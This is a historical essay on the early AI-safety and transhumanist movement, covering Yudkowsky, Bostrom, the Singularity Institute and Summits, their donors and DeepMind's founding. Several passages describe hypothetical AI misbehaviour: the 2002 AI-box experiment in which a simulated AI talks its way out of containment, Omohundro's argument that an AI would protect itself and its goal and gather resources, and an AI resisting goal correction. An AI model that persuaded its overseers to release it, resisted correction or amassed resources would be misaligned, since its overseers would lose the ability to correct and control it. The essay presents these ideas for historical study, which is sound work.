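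That May, Yudkowsky released a new version of the design and announced, "The theory of general intelligence has arrived" (Yudkowsky, 2000). He signed the message as a member of the Extropy Institute and a senior associate of the Foresight Institute, which carried the news on its own site. His theory made him think a small private team might be enough after all, so by September he had marked large parts of the January plan as obsolete, including the open-source project and the new industry.

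Yudkowsky had also found a backer in Brian Atkins, an internet entrepreneur he had met on the Extropians' list. On 27 July 2000 the two of them and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Atlanta, with money from Brian Atkins. This is one of the clearest cases in which the list led to an organisation.

Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* gives the purpose on the institute's tax returns for 2000 to 2006 as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". The capital F refers to Friendly AI, Yudkowsky's name for superintelligent AI designed to be good for people. But safety may not have been the institute's original aim. Charities file a return after the year has ended, and under the plan Yudkowsky had published seven months before the founding, the machine would choose its own goals.

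### Why goals have to be designed in

Yudkowsky's early confidence rested on an argument with three steps. First, if nothing is really right or wrong, no choice matters, so people can ignore that possibility when deciding what to do. Second, if something is right, a sufficiently intelligent mind will discover what it is. Third, that mind will then act on what it has discovered. The argument implied that people should make the machine as intelligent as possible, as soon as possible, without trying to shape its values. Good had considered something similar in 1982. In a passage that lukeprog quotes, he wrote that philosophers had made little progress in 2,500 years, so one option was to build the machine first and then ask it to solve the problems of ethics.

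The last step is the weak one, because a superintelligence could know what is right and still not do it. Suppose one superintelligence works out which outcomes are best and picks the plan that leads to them. A second is identical except for one instruction at the start of its decision procedure, which makes it pick the plan that leads to the worst outcomes. It has the same knowledge, including of what is right, and plans just as well. Intelligence affects how well a machine reaches its goal, but the goal has to come from somewhere else. Years later, in the essay *That Tiny Note of Discord*, Yudkowsky wrote that his mistake was assuming that whatever is right must also be an argument that compels every possible mind.

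In December 1998 Yudkowsky told Bostrom that building concern for people into AI was exactly the wrong answer. By June 2001 he had written a book-length proposal for doing so, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*. In it he argued that AIs could differ greatly from people psychologically and that these differences "are subject to our design decisions" (Yudkowsky, 2001). Evolution gave people anger and a wish for status, but an AI would lack both, and would also lack kindness, unless someone built them in.

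He still feared that the programmers' mistakes about what is good would become permanent. He proposed that the AI treat what its programmers told it about goals as evidence of what they were trying to describe. If they said they had made a mistake, it would then have a reason to accept the correction, whereas an AI with a fixed goal would have a reason to resist. He no longer trusted intelligence to find the right values by itself, but he still thought his own team should build the AI and could do it soon. In July 2001 the institute started work on a programming language for building it.

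Much of the discussion took place on SL4, an email list that began in February 2000. The name stands for "Shock Level Four", the highest level on Yudkowsky's scale of how much future technology a person can contemplate without alarm. Members did not have to persuade newcomers that superintelligence was possible, so they could argue about how to deal with it. One popular suggestion was to keep the AI in a sealed computer and only talk to it. Vinge had already objected in 1993 that an AI that thought a million times faster than its captors would eventually talk its way out.

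Yudkowsky tested the idea in 2002 by playing the AI in text conversations with two volunteers. Both were sure they would keep the AI locked up, but both let it out. Yudkowsky kept the conversations secret, so nobody else can judge how he persuaded them. Two volunteers from a friendly mailing list are also a very small sample. Still, if a person can sometimes persuade someone to release the AI, it is hard to be confident that a superintelligence could not. Members of SL4 saw this as a reason to work on what the AI would want.

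The larger change in Yudkowsky's thinking came after that. *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age*, the LessWrong Wiki's index to his essays about these years, dates it to roughly 2000 to 2003, with the final step in 2003. In one of those essays, *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (Yudkowsky, 2008), he described realising that his earlier project could have killed everyone if it had worked, and that nothing in nature would have prevented it. He concluded that he was not ready to build an AI and had to work out the theory first. Legg commented on the post.

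The essays are Yudkowsky's recollections, written when he was using his mistakes to teach other people how to think. The list archives and dated drafts support his account of the earlier stages. The institute's record also fits a change around 2003, the year it cancelled the programming language, although a shortage of money and programmers could also explain the cancellation. The institute still intended to build an AI, but it now planned to develop a theory of goals first. In an April 2003 update to SL4, Yudkowsky wrote that the institute needed "extremely bright programmers", and he hoped to attract them by writing a book about rationality.

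In 2004 he proposed an answer to the question of which goals an AI should have. Under "coherent extrapolated volition", the AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be, and it would act where those wishes agreed. He kept some of his old hope, since the AI would still have to discover the answer. But the answer would now depend on facts about human beings, and the AI would look for it only because its designers had built it to.

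### Existential risk and the posthuman future

Bostrom reached similar priorities by a different route. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), he argued that superhuman AI would probably arrive within the first third of the 21st century. In 2002 he published *Existential Risks* in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, which transhumanists had started in 1998 as the *Journal of Transhumanism*. His definition of existential risk covered a permanent loss of potential as well as extinction.

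Bostrom sorted the possible disasters into four groups, three of which make sense only in relation to a posthuman future. A "bang" is sudden extinction. In a "crunch", people survive but never develop into posthumanity. In a "shriek", posthumanity arrives in some form but realises only a narrow part of what was possible and desirable, for example because one uploaded mind takes over the world. In a "whimper", a posthuman civilisation gradually loses everything worth valuing. Among the bangs, he ranked the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology as the most probable and a badly programmed superintelligence fourth. His example of the latter was a machine that is asked to solve a mathematical problem and turns the solar system into a calculator, killing the person who asked.

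Under Bostrom's definition, a permanent worldwide ban on advanced technology would be an existential disaster even if everyone lived comfortably from then on, because humanity would have lost its potential. Someone who accepts the whole definition can therefore support delay and precautions but not a permanent ban, although someone who cares only about extinction could support one.

A year later, in *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom estimated how many future lives are lost by delaying space settlement. He took the position of a total utilitarian, who wants to maximize the total well-being of everyone who ever lives. The local supercluster of galaxies contains about 10^13 stars. With mature nanotechnology, people might use the energy of each star to run 10^42 computer operations a second, and simulating a human mind might take 10^17. The supercluster could then support 10^38 minds at once. If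 each lives for a century, every century of delay in settling the supercluster means 10^38 fewer lives, or about 10^29 a second by Bostrom's estimate. Readers who doubt that a simulation can be a person could use his more cautious figure for biological humans, about 10^14 lives a second.

Bostrom concluded from this that improving the chance of survival matters more than building quickly. Suppose a good future would last T years, the chance of reaching it is p, and people delay it by d years. If each year is worth the same, the expected value is p(T − d). Raising p by one percentage point is worth any delay shorter than 0.01T/(p + 0.01). Galaxies last for billions of years, but even if T is only one billion, the break-even delay is 10 million years when survival is already 99% likely and 20 million when it is 49% likely. Bostrom's own figure was "over 10 million years".

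The number of lives per second cancels out of this formula because it multiplies the losses from delay and from extinction equally. The result depends on how long the future is compared with any delay that people could cause. The huge numbers do matter when comparing the value of reducing existential risk with that of helping people who are alive now.

Bostrom had therefore started from a transhumanist goal, a universe full of posthuman minds, and derived a reason to be careful. His argument is a clear example of what Taillandier calls the scalar picture of the future. But it does not imply that slower is safer, so people who accept everything in *Astronomical Waste* can still disagree about whether to start an AI company. Yudkowsky's plan of January 2000 had also put survival first, and it called for hurry. In another 2003 paper, Bostrom wrote that getting superintelligence before nanotechnology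 might let people avoid the dangers of nanotechnology, while the reverse order would expose them to the dangers of both.

The main objection is that Bostrom counted a happy person who never comes to exist as a loss, much like a death. Many philosophers think that an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for someone, and people who never exist cannot miss anything. Bostrom accepted in the paper that this view makes speed much more important, because people alive today will die of old age if the technology comes too late.

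In 2003 a little under 1% of the world's population died. If only existing people count, and the technology would give survivors very long lives, each year of delay loses almost 1% of the possible benefit. By this rough calculation, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of about a year, whereas a total utilitarian would accept 10 million years. A transhumanist who mainly wants to live forever, as many early Extropians did, has good reason to prefer the one-year figure.

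*Astronomical Waste* appeared in *Utilitas*, a mainstream journal of moral philosophy. In 2005 (some sources say 2003), Bostrom also gained an academic base for the subject when the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) opened at the University of Oxford. It was part of a new school funded by James Martin, a wealthy author and computing consultant. Anders Sandberg, from the Extropians' list, soon joined as a researcher. Bostrom later wrote *Superintelligence* at the institute.

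## 2006 to 2012: Singularity Summits, wealthy donors and the link to Google

The Singularity Institute moved from Atlanta to the San Francisco Bay Area in February 2005. By the end of the year it had gained a wealthy supporter, Peter Thiel, who had co-founded the payments company PayPal and was running a hedge fund. According to Timelines, Thiel offered to match up to $100,000 in donations from others, and the institute reached that amount by February 2006. He joined its board of advisers that month. In May he helped moderate the first Singularity Summit, a public conference that took place every year until 2012 and brought ideas from the Extropians' list to investors and AI researchers.

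### The Summits

Stanford University hosted the first Summit on 13 May 2006, and admission was free. Yudkowsky (2006) forwarded the press release to the Extropians' list in *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13*. The co-sponsors included Thiel's hedge fund, Kurzweil's website, the drug company United Therapeutics, a student transhumanist group and the Singularity Institute. Fight Aging!, in *The Singularity Summit at Stanford, May 13th*, called the institute the "principal driving force" behind the event.

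Five speakers (Drexler, Peterson, More, Bostrom and Yudkowsky) came from the circles around the Extropians and the Foresight Institute. Another speaker, Sebastian Thrun, ran Stanford's AI laboratory and had led the team that won a $2 million race for driverless cars. The environmental writer Bill McKibben gave his talk, "Being good enough", from Maine as a life-size 3D image. The programme covered the dangers of AI from the first year, when Bostrom spoke about AI and existential risk.

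Later Summits lasted two days, and from 2009 they alternated between New York and the Bay Area. Bailey (2007), in *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?*, put attendance at the second Summit at about 600. *Singularity Summit*, the archive of the institute later renamed MIRI, says attendance was usually over 800. The archived programmes list Kurzweil in all seven years, Yudkowsky in five and Thiel in four. They also list Peter Norvig, Google's research director; Intel's chief technology officer; and David Ferrucci, who presented Watson, IBM's quiz-winning program. These three mostly talked about their own companies' work, and their presence doesn't show that they accepted the futurists' conclusions.

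At the 2007 Summit, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro made an argument that later became central to AI safety. He said that a self-improving AI would come to behave like the perfectly rational agent of economics textbooks. Such an agent avoids waste, because wasted resources do nothing for its goal. It protects itself and its goal, because it cannot achieve the goal if someone destroys it or gives it a different one. It also gathers more resources, which help with almost any goal, and looks for new ways to use them. The AI could therefore compete with people even if it had nothing against them. Omohundro thus offered a reason why a superintelligence might destroy humanity as a side effect, as Clemmensen had warned the Extropians in 1996. He hoped that people could teach AIs values such as love and compassion.

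Other speakers were mainly excited. Peter Voss, who had helped Goertzel choose the term AGI, wrongly told the same audience that AI would almost certainly arrive within ten years and probably within five.

The 2010 Summit began with a reception in an apartment that Thiel had lent for the evening. According to The Independent's *Revenge of the nerds*, the institute's president, Michael Vassar, saw only two possible futures: robots would kill you and everyone you love, or "you are going to live forever". Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist and former games designer, told the newspaper that he was interested in the Singularity but was not a singularitarian, and found the idea "a bit Californian". He thought AI was so far from being dangerous that researchers needed to do much more work before they could analyse the dangers properly. He also wanted to create a laboratory where computer scientists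 and neuroscientists would work together towards AGI.

Shane Legg spoke that year about measuring machine intelligence. His formula scores a program on how well it does across a huge range of environments, with more weight on simple ones. In its usual form, the score is the sum, over all environments, of 2^(−K) × V, where V is the reward the program can expect in an environment and K is the length of the shortest description of that environment. Nobody can compute this sum exactly, so Legg presented an automated test that used a sample of more than 1,000 environments.

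An attendee's blog post, *Quantifying Artificial Intelligence* (2010), called this the most interesting talk of the Summit. The writer wondered whether the environments favoured the program Legg had tested. He also worried that someone with enough computing power might use the test to breed better and better programs until they produced a superhuman AI, which would almost certainly be unfriendly. The test could therefore help people build AI as well as forecast it.

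The conference gave investors and researchers something they could not easily get from an email list. Investors could meet researchers in person, and researchers who wanted to build AGI, still an unfashionable aim, found an audience that took it seriously and included people who could fund it. Speakers at the 2009 Summit tried to "persuade tech savvy venture capitalists to open their wallets", according to Forbes (2009), and the programme included a venture capital panel and talks by the AI theorists Marcus Hutter and Jürgen Schmidhuber. When the institute's staff visited the Swiss AI laboratory IDSIA in December 2012, the notice for their talk described the institute as "a networking center for scientists, entrepreneurs, and investors". DeepMind's founders used the 2010 Summit to get an introduction to Thiel.

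Supporters also hoped the Summits would make the subject respectable. *SIAI* (2011), a prospective donor's analysis of the institute's tax filings, argued that favourable press coverage would encourage experts who wanted to help but were afraid of "social condemnation". This is plausible. Norvig and other established researchers agreed to appear, and Norvig came back in 2012, which is better evidence than attendance figures and magazine articles, which can't confirm it.

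### Who paid for the Singularity Institute

The institute was small enough for a few donors to keep it going. In 2007 Thiel gave $125,000, Robert Zahra $123,000 and Brian Cartmell $75,000. These gifts made up most of its public support that year, according to *SIAI*. In 2009 the institute discovered a theft of $118,803, almost as much as Thiel had given in 2007.

The Summit was at first an expense, costing about $102,000 in 2007. The institute started charging for registration in 2008, and by 2010 the Summit was making a surplus. The figures below come from ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, which summarises the tax filings. The programme income in 2010, and probably in 2011 and 2012, came from the Summit.

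| Year | Donations | Programme income | Asset sales | Total revenue |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2010 | $756,000 | $159,000 | $0 | $915,000 |
| 2011 | $664,000 | $282,000 | $0 | $946,000 |
| 2012 | $1,006,000 | $295,000 | $332,000 | $1,634,000 |
| 2013 | $1,329,000 | $1,000 | $366,000 | $1,722,000 |

Thiel continued to give until 2015. MIRI's *Top Contributors* puts his foundation's total at $1,627,000. Inside Philanthropy's *Thiel Foundation* gives the same figure, along with $3.5 million for anti-ageing research and more than $1 million for a plan to build floating communities at sea. AI was therefore one of several futurist causes he supported, and it received less than anti-ageing research.

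Thiel's worries also differed from Yudkowsky's. At the 2009 Summit, someone asked what would happen if the rich got the new technologies and the poor did not. Thiel answered that he was more concerned that the advances would not happen at all, according to IEET's *Singularity Summit Coverage*. But he also said he wanted research on how to make AI friendly, and he called the institute "a very leveraged kind of philanthropy" because a small sum could make a big difference there. Someone can want AI soon and still pay for work on making it safe, so his gifts are poor evidence that he shared the institute's fears.

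Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who co-founded Skype, was closer to the institute's view of the danger. He made his first large gift in the winter of 2010 to 2011, when he and the entrepreneur Edwin Evans matched other donations up to $125,000. He spoke at the next two Summits. By April 2026 MIRI credited him with $1,631,447, almost exactly as much as Thiel. That total covers all the years since and includes matching funds his support attracted, so it does not mean the two men gave equally during the Summit years.

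Many smaller donors came through LessWrong. Timelines reports that several of the larger donors first came across the institute through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a serial novel that Yudkowsky began publishing online in 2010, in which Harry reasons like a scientist. In *The $125,000 Summer Singularity Challenge* (2011), 19 backers offered to match gifts from readers. They included Luke Nosek, another co-founder of PayPal, and "Clippy", an anonymous LessWrong user who posed as an AI whose goal was to make as many paperclips as possible. One reader gave $5,100, his entire bank balance, and another gave £300, a tenth of the pay from a summer internship. A third gave about $1,047, which Google matched under its scheme for employees.

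Thiel's money probably made the institute larger, and its income began to rise sharply when new large donors arrived in 2006. However, Zahra gave nearly as much in 2007, and the gifts from readers show that the institute was building its own base of donors. Thiel's name and contacts may have been harder to replace than his money.

MIRI's public donor list names only donors who gave at least $5,000 and wish to be recognised. The financier and sex offender Jeffrey Epstein is not on it, but this does not establish whether he gave.

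### Kurzweil's argument from accelerating returns

Thiel and Tallinn supported an organisation that worried about AI, whereas Kurzweil offered a mostly hopeful forecast. He argued that people use each generation of technology to build the next, so information technology improves exponentially, and the rate of growth itself tends to rise. He plotted how much computing a fixed sum could buy and extended the curve until it reached his estimate of the human brain's computing capacity. He expected researchers to get the software by scanning the brain and copying its methods. In 2006 he forecast that computers would pass the Turing test, in which a machine must converse like a person, by 2029. By the 2040s, he said, civilisation would be "billions of times more intelligent".

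The hardware half of the argument is fairly robust to errors about the brain. If the computing power that $1,000 can buy doubles every year, it grows about a billionfold in 30 years. If the brain needs 1,000 times more computing than Kurzweil thought, reaching that level takes only ten more doublings, or ten years. The software half is less robust, because even with a fast enough computer, researchers would still have to work out which program to run. In 2010 Kurzweil still thought a full simulation of the brain was only two decades away.

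Norvig challenged the general claim of accelerating change at the 2007 Summit, pointing out that world output had grown by a steady 1.6% a year over the past century and that life expectancy showed no acceleration either. Kurzweil replied that he was mainly talking about information technology, and that output figures miss improvements in quality. For example, an Apple II cost $2,275 in 1977, while a far better iMac cost $1,149 thirty years later. This is a fair point about measurement, but if only computing accelerates, the general claim still needs a reason why the rest of life will change just as fast.

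Good's intelligence explosion could provide that explanation, since AIs might do the research in every other field. But it is a separate argument. Yudkowsky told the same audience that Good's explosion, Kurzweil's accelerating change and Vinge's unforeseeable Singularity were three different ideas. People can therefore reject Kurzweil's curves and still fear an explosion. Kurzweil's and Good's views also suggest different dangers. Kurzweil expected people to merge with their machines, which would leave no separate AI to take over. He still asked in 2006 how humans would stay in control, but Goertzel complained in 2010 that he played down the uncertainty of creating things "massively more capable than us".

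Speakers also questioned whether anyone could forecast AI. At the 2012 Summit, Stuart Armstrong of FHI presented a study of 95 forecasts, which found that people tended to predict that AI was 15 to 25 years away, no matter when they made the prediction, and that experts did no better than non-experts. The Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) reported the findings with approval, but it now carries a note that they rest on an error in the data.

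### Singularity University and Google

Kurzweil also had an institution for spreading his forecast: Singularity University, which he co-founded and which began teaching in 2009 on a NASA research site a few miles from Google's headquarters. It ran programmes for students and business leaders on how to use fast-improving technologies. Google was a founding corporate partner and gave it $1.5 million a year for a time, according to Wikipedia's *Singularity University*. That annual sum was more than the Singularity Institute's entire revenue in either 2010 or 2011. Nokia, Autodesk and the biotechnology company Genentech were also early backers, so the programme drew support from companies with no plan to build AGI.

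On 6 December 2012 Singularity University (2012) announced that it had bought the Summit. It also acquired the Singularity Institute's brand and domain, singularity.org, so the institute had to rename itself and became MIRI the following month. The institute's director, Luke Muehlhauser, said that the meaning of "Singularity" had broadened since 2000. Singularity University planned to organise the conference around its own subjects, including energy, medicine and entrepreneurship as well as AI.

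The sale came seven months after the charity evaluator GiveWell had declined to recommend the institute. Muehlhauser told supporters that twelve years of movement-building had succeeded enough for the institute to "pivot to research". Most of the proceeds went into a separate fund for a team to work on Friendly AI, so money from the most optimistic and popular part of the movement helped pay for technical work on the dangers of AI. Neither organisation announced a price. The asset sales in the tax filings may include the Summit, but the filings' summary does not identify the assets sold. Singularity University did not continue the Summit in its original form.

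That same month Google hired Kurzweil as a director of engineering (Farman calls him an adviser). The appointment gave the best-known advocate of the Singularity a position at a company with the money and computers to pursue AGI. His forecasts did not keep him from a senior job there, which is evidence that they had some legitimacy by 2012.

There is no proof that Kurzweil changed what Google built. Google was funding Singularity University before it hired him, so its leaders may have hired him because they were already interested in his ideas. The company also employed Norvig, who had publicly doubted that progress was accelerating. Google later started Calico, a company that researches life extension, which Farman presents as part of transhumanism's effect on Silicon Valley. The order of events fits that reading, but Google's founders could have wanted both Kurzweil and Calico for reasons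 of their own.

### What studies of transhumanists add

Farman argues that Silicon Valley and transhumanism changed each other. Technology money strengthened the movement's libertarian side, and goals such as mind uploading and defeating death gained ground in the industry as transhumanists moved into powerful positions. He also thinks the movement values only the kinds of intelligence that a computer can reproduce. If he is right, the movement's influence would show in what companies count as intelligence as well as in how soon they expect to build it.

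Most of the ethnographies Farman surveys examine what kind of person the movement produces. Anya Bernstein found that Russian transhumanists care more about family and the collective than American ones do, but face a similar tension between seeking endless life and dwelling on the end of the world. Jon Bialecki found that Mormon transhumanists connect the movement to their beliefs about resurrection and people becoming gods. Both studies suggest people can adopt transhumanist hopes without adopting Silicon Valley's politics.

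Jeffrey (2025) asked more directly about research and money in *Implications of Transhumanist Future Visions on Present-Day Social and Technological Innovation*, a doctoral study at York University in Toronto. The study used interviews with transhumanists about what they expected and how this affected investment, and with engineers, scientists and innovators about whether such visions shaped their work. It treats a forecast as something that affects the present, since a promise can attract the money and staff that help to fulfil it.

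Jeffrey's project began with Singularity University and its claims about the future. Jeffrey argues that transhumanist visions shape research priorities and funding, but found the effects more "nuanced, complicated and marginal" than expected. The movement's vagueness allowed people with different aims to work together, but also split them. The Summits had shown the same pattern. In 2010 More, who had co-founded the Extropians, told The Independent that he was not a singularitarian because the idea relied too heavily on one method of forecasting.

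Some of Jeffrey's interviewees were also scholars who write about the movement, which makes it harder to separate evidence from commentary. The study focuses most on sensory devices, cyborg experiments and anti-ageing treatments. Researchers in those fields may depend far more on believers for money than AI researchers did once Google began to hire them.

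## 2009 to 2021: DeepMind's founding, its sale to Google and the search for outside oversight

In 2010, people who wanted to build AGI had few places to ask for money. The founders of DeepMind, a London start-up, found their first large investor through the Singularity Summit. One of them, Shane Legg, had known futurists for about a decade and had published his views on superintelligence before founding the company, so readers can compare what he wanted with what DeepMind later did.

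### Legg's thesis and the Halloween scenario

After Webmind closed, Legg did a doctorate at the Swiss laboratory IDSIA. USI's notice of his thesis defence, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), lists Marcus Hutter as adviser and Jürgen Schmidhuber as co-adviser. Hutter had devised AIXI, a mathematical model of a perfectly intelligent agent, and Legg's thesis explored what such agents could do.

AIXI starts out knowing nothing about its world. At each step it takes an action and receives an observation and a reward. It considers all computer programs, drops those that could not have produced what it has observed so far, and gives each of the rest a weight of 2^(−L), where L is the program's length in bits. A program ten bits shorter than another therefore counts 1,024 times as much, which makes precise the rule that people should prefer simple explanations. For each possible plan, AIXI multiplies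 the reward each program predicts by the program's weight and adds up the results. It then takes the first step of the plan with the highest total.

No computer can run AIXI, because there are infinitely many programs to consider. In *Machine super intelligence*, Legg (2008) examined the limits real machines face in approximating it, and ended with the implications of superintelligence for people. He thought a superintelligent machine would come close to absolute power, and that careful preparation might both avert disaster and bring great prosperity. AIXI also illustrates the danger, because it pursues whatever its reward signal measures, however badly its designers chose that signal. Yudkowsky had concluded a few years earlier that a machine would not have good goals just because it was intelligent.

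The Canadian branch of the Singularity Institute reportedly gave Legg a $10,000 prize for the thesis. The evidence is thin. *Shane Legg*, a 2023 copy of his Wikipedia entry, traces the claim to the introduction of an email interview on a self-published blog. If the story is right, the prize came too late to influence the research, but it shows that people at the institute valued his work before he had a company.

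On 31 October 2009 Legg spoke to about 50 people at a meeting of the British transhumanist group UKH+ at Birkbeck College in London. *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020’s* (Wood, 2009) describes the last of his 43 slides. Legg assumed that by the early 2020s many people would own desktop computers capable of a petaflop, or 10^15 operations a second. He also assumed that researchers would have powerful algorithms for deep belief networks, an early kind of deep neural network, and would understand fairly well how the brain learns from rewards. Many groups would then be trying to build a brain-like AGI. The most promising groups would get time on supercomputers a thousand times faster than the desktops, and superintelligence might suddenly appear. Legg expected that nobody would have a practical theory of Friendly AI by then.

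Legg had some evidence for each step. A program called MC-AIXI, which approximates AIXI by sampling possible futures, had already learned noughts and crosses, rock-paper-scissors and a simple version of Pac-Man without anyone programming in a strategy. Neuroscientists could switch parts of the reward system on and off in genetically modified mice. When he asked several of them whether they would understand that system by 2020, they typically said it would happen well before then.

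His hardware forecast was good, since the first officially ranked supercomputer to reach 10^18 operations a second appeared in 2022. Researchers also still lacked a practical theory of Friendly AI. But the systems that became powerful in the early 2020s were language models, which learned mostly by predicting text, and their designers did not need to understand the brain's reward system in detail.

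Wood considered two responses to the scenario. People could try to shift AI research towards Friendly AI, which would be hard because so many independent groups were working around the world. Or they could look for reasons to think AGI would take longer, which he considered reckless. Legg instead co-founded a company to build AGI within about a year.

### One safe design or several teams

Legg had explained his reasoning in a 2009 blog post. As he understood it, the Singularity Institute thought AGI was so dangerous that only one centrally coordinated project, working towards a provably correct design, had any hope of being safe. He thought betting everything on one heavily constrained project would almost certainly fail. He proposed something like a venture capital company for AGI, which would back several promising teams, drop those that made no progress and replace them with others. People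 would develop general ideas about safety in the background. Once a team was making serious progress, the focus would switch to making its design as safe as possible.

Legg had also written in 2006 about the difficulty of defining friendliness formally. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel cites him on this point and adds that proving a system friendly would probably require dramatic advances in several branches of mathematics. A less careful project might therefore finish its system before a careful one had completed such a proof.

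Yudkowsky's main objection was that safety work has to start at the beginning of an AI project. In a conversation published by Open Philanthropy (2013), a grant-maker that later became the largest funder of AI safety, he said he had never had much hope of approaching "a random AGI project" near the end and handing it results that would make its AI safe. He said the builders would need to have worked "from the ground up" with far more concern than existing AI projects showed.

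The disagreement depends partly on how suddenly AGI arrives. Legg's plan makes sense if a team sees the danger a few years ahead and can still change its design, because by then researchers would know what kind of system they had to make safe. In 1998 Yudkowsky had thought an AI might go from superhuman scientific ability to the Singularity in as little as an hour, which would leave no time for a change of focus. Legg's own Halloween scenario, in which superintelligence appears suddenly on a borrowed supercomputer, raises the same problem for his plan. A fund that drops slow teams also discourages extra care, because careful teams are more likely to look slow.

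DeepMind followed roughly the order Legg had proposed in 2009. It began working on learning algorithms at once, without waiting for a theory of Friendly AI, while Legg thought about safety alongside that work. In a 2011 interview with a LessWrong member, he called AI his number one risk for the century and gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028. DeepMind assembled a technical safety team only around 2016, after its algorithms had begun to produce impressive results.

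Legg's co-founder Demis Hassabis wanted one group to bring the best researchers together, and the company did not become a fund for competing teams. The journalist Sebastian Mallaby writes in *The Infinity Machine* (2026), a history of DeepMind, that Hassabis was "never part of the Singularity crowd" but shared its assumption that a "singleton", a single project with no close rivals to rush it, offered the best chance of safety. Hassabis imagined elite scientists working together in a secluded research centre, according to *Book review*, a LessWrong post about Mallaby's book. His preference for a single project put him closer to the Singularity Institute than to Legg, although he did not share the institute's demand for a provably correct design.

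### How DeepMind found its first investors

A lecture on AGI brought Legg and Hassabis together at the Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit at University College London, where both were researchers. They discussed founding a company with Mustafa Suleyman, a friend of the Hassabis family who had helped set up a telephone counselling service for young Muslims. Suleyman had worked on social problems and had no comparable history with the futurists.

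Hassabis recalled the pitch in an interview with McDowell (2026): "Step one: Solve intelligence. Step two: Use it to solve everything else." He said people were "quite confused". The plan was hard to sell to ordinary venture capitalists because it included no obvious product and nobody knew how long the first step would take.

In August 2010 both men spoke at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco. In *DeepMind and Google*, Hodson describes Hassabis, then 34, hesitating on stage before saying "AGI". Peter Thiel supported the conference and the institute that ran it, and he was rich enough to risk money on an unusual venture.

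Cade Metz wrote in The New York Times in 2021 that Yudkowsky introduced Thiel to Legg and Hassabis at Thiel's San Francisco townhouse, and that Thiel's firm invested that autumn. In his book *Genius Makers*, published the same year, Metz wrote that Hassabis prepared for the meeting knowing that other guests would be pitching companies. Hassabis, a former chess prodigy, instead talked to Thiel, also a strong player, about why chess had lasted. He suggested that the bishop and the knight create a tension because they are worth about the same but move differently. Thiel invited the founders back to make a proper pitch.

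*Book Review*, an essay in the newsletter Millicosm, recounts an extra step in Mallaby's account, in which Legg first introduced Hassabis to Yudkowsky, who then introduced them both to Thiel. Mallaby also gives more credit to Luke Nosek, a partner at Thiel's investment firm, Founders Fund. In an interview summarised by Shortform (2026), Mallaby said that Nosek championed the investment when most people thought AI was a dead end, and that Thiel encouraged such bets by giving his partners autonomy. Nosek was also one of the backers who matched LessWrong readers' gifts to the Singularity Institute in 2011.

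The two accounts agree that Yudkowsky made the introduction, but they are not fully independent, because both journalists interviewed people at DeepMind. Mallaby spent more than thirty hours with Hassabis, according to his publisher, Penguin Random House. The founders might have reached Thiel without Yudkowsky's help, since they were speaking at a conference Thiel supported and were guests in his house. It is much harder to see how they would have got that far without the Summit, so the conference probably mattered more than the introduction.

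Founders Fund invested about £1.4 million in DeepMind. Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder who was also funding the Singularity Institute, became an early investor and adviser. He told GiveWell (2011) that he knew little about the institute's research but that it was the first group to bring the problem of Friendly AI to his attention. In his experience, AI developers were often unaware of the problem, so he had a reason to want a voice inside a company trying to build AGI.

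Elon Musk invested after meeting Hassabis in 2012 through Thiel's circle. He said in 2014 that he had invested to keep an eye on AI, not for a financial return. DeepMind also raised money outside the futurist network, from Horizons Ventures, the investment firm of the Hong Kong billionaire Li Ka-shing.

By late 2012, Thiel did not want to invest more in DeepMind. *Book review* reports Mallaby's explanation that the company had become too expensive and too mainstream. The reviewer finds the second reason bizarre for 2012, but it makes more sense for an investor who looks for ideas that almost everyone else rejects. That autumn, a neural network from Geoffrey Hinton's group in Toronto had won a major image-recognition contest, and large companies were starting to pay attention. *Book Review*, in another newsletter, reports that Thiel also objected to DeepMind's location and compared investing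 in British AI to investing in Cambodia.

That December, Hinton and two students auctioned their new company. DeepMind bid, but it could offer only its own shares and soon dropped out. Google won with $44 million, about twenty times what Founders Fund had first put into DeepMind. The futurist network had funded an idea that few others would back, but it was not providing enough money to compete for the best-known researchers once the idea became popular.

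### What neuroscience, games and commerce contributed

Hassabis wanted to build AI long before he met Legg. He told Fast Company Middle East that by the age of 16 or 17 it was obvious to him that he would spend his career on it. According to UX Magazine's *Inside The Infinity Machine*, he read Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach* at Cambridge in 1994 and concluded that formal logic could not be the whole answer to intelligence. He had already helped design the computer game *Theme Park*. He later ran a games studio and then took a doctorate in neuroscience, studying the role of the hippocampus, a part of the brain, in memory and imagination.

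His background shows in the work that made DeepMind famous. In 2013 the company presented a program that learned to play seven Atari games from the screen's pixels and the score. It learned by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns which ones lead to reward. Its neural network estimated how much future score each move would bring. If a move scored r points and led to a new screen, the target for that estimate was r + γ × m, where m was the network's estimate for the best move from the new screen and γ was a number slightly below 1 that made later points count for less. The program then adjusted the network to bring its estimate closer to the target.

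Training on the frames in order worked badly because each frame looks almost the same as the one before. DeepMind's researchers had the program store its past experiences and learn from random samples of them. The idea was twenty years old, and they compared it to the hippocampus replaying recent experience. By 2015 the program had learned 49 games and scored at least 75% as high as a professional human tester on 29 of them.

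Games were useful for ordinary reasons: they provide a clear score, a computer can play them much faster than a person can, and a failed experiment wastes only computer time. Testing a program on many games also comes close to measuring intelligence as Legg defined it, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Joel Veness, who had worked on MC-AIXI, helped create the Atari test collection at the University of Alberta and later joined DeepMind. So part of the company's research can be traced to Legg's doctoral work, although the theory came from academic computer science and does not depend on transhumanist premises.

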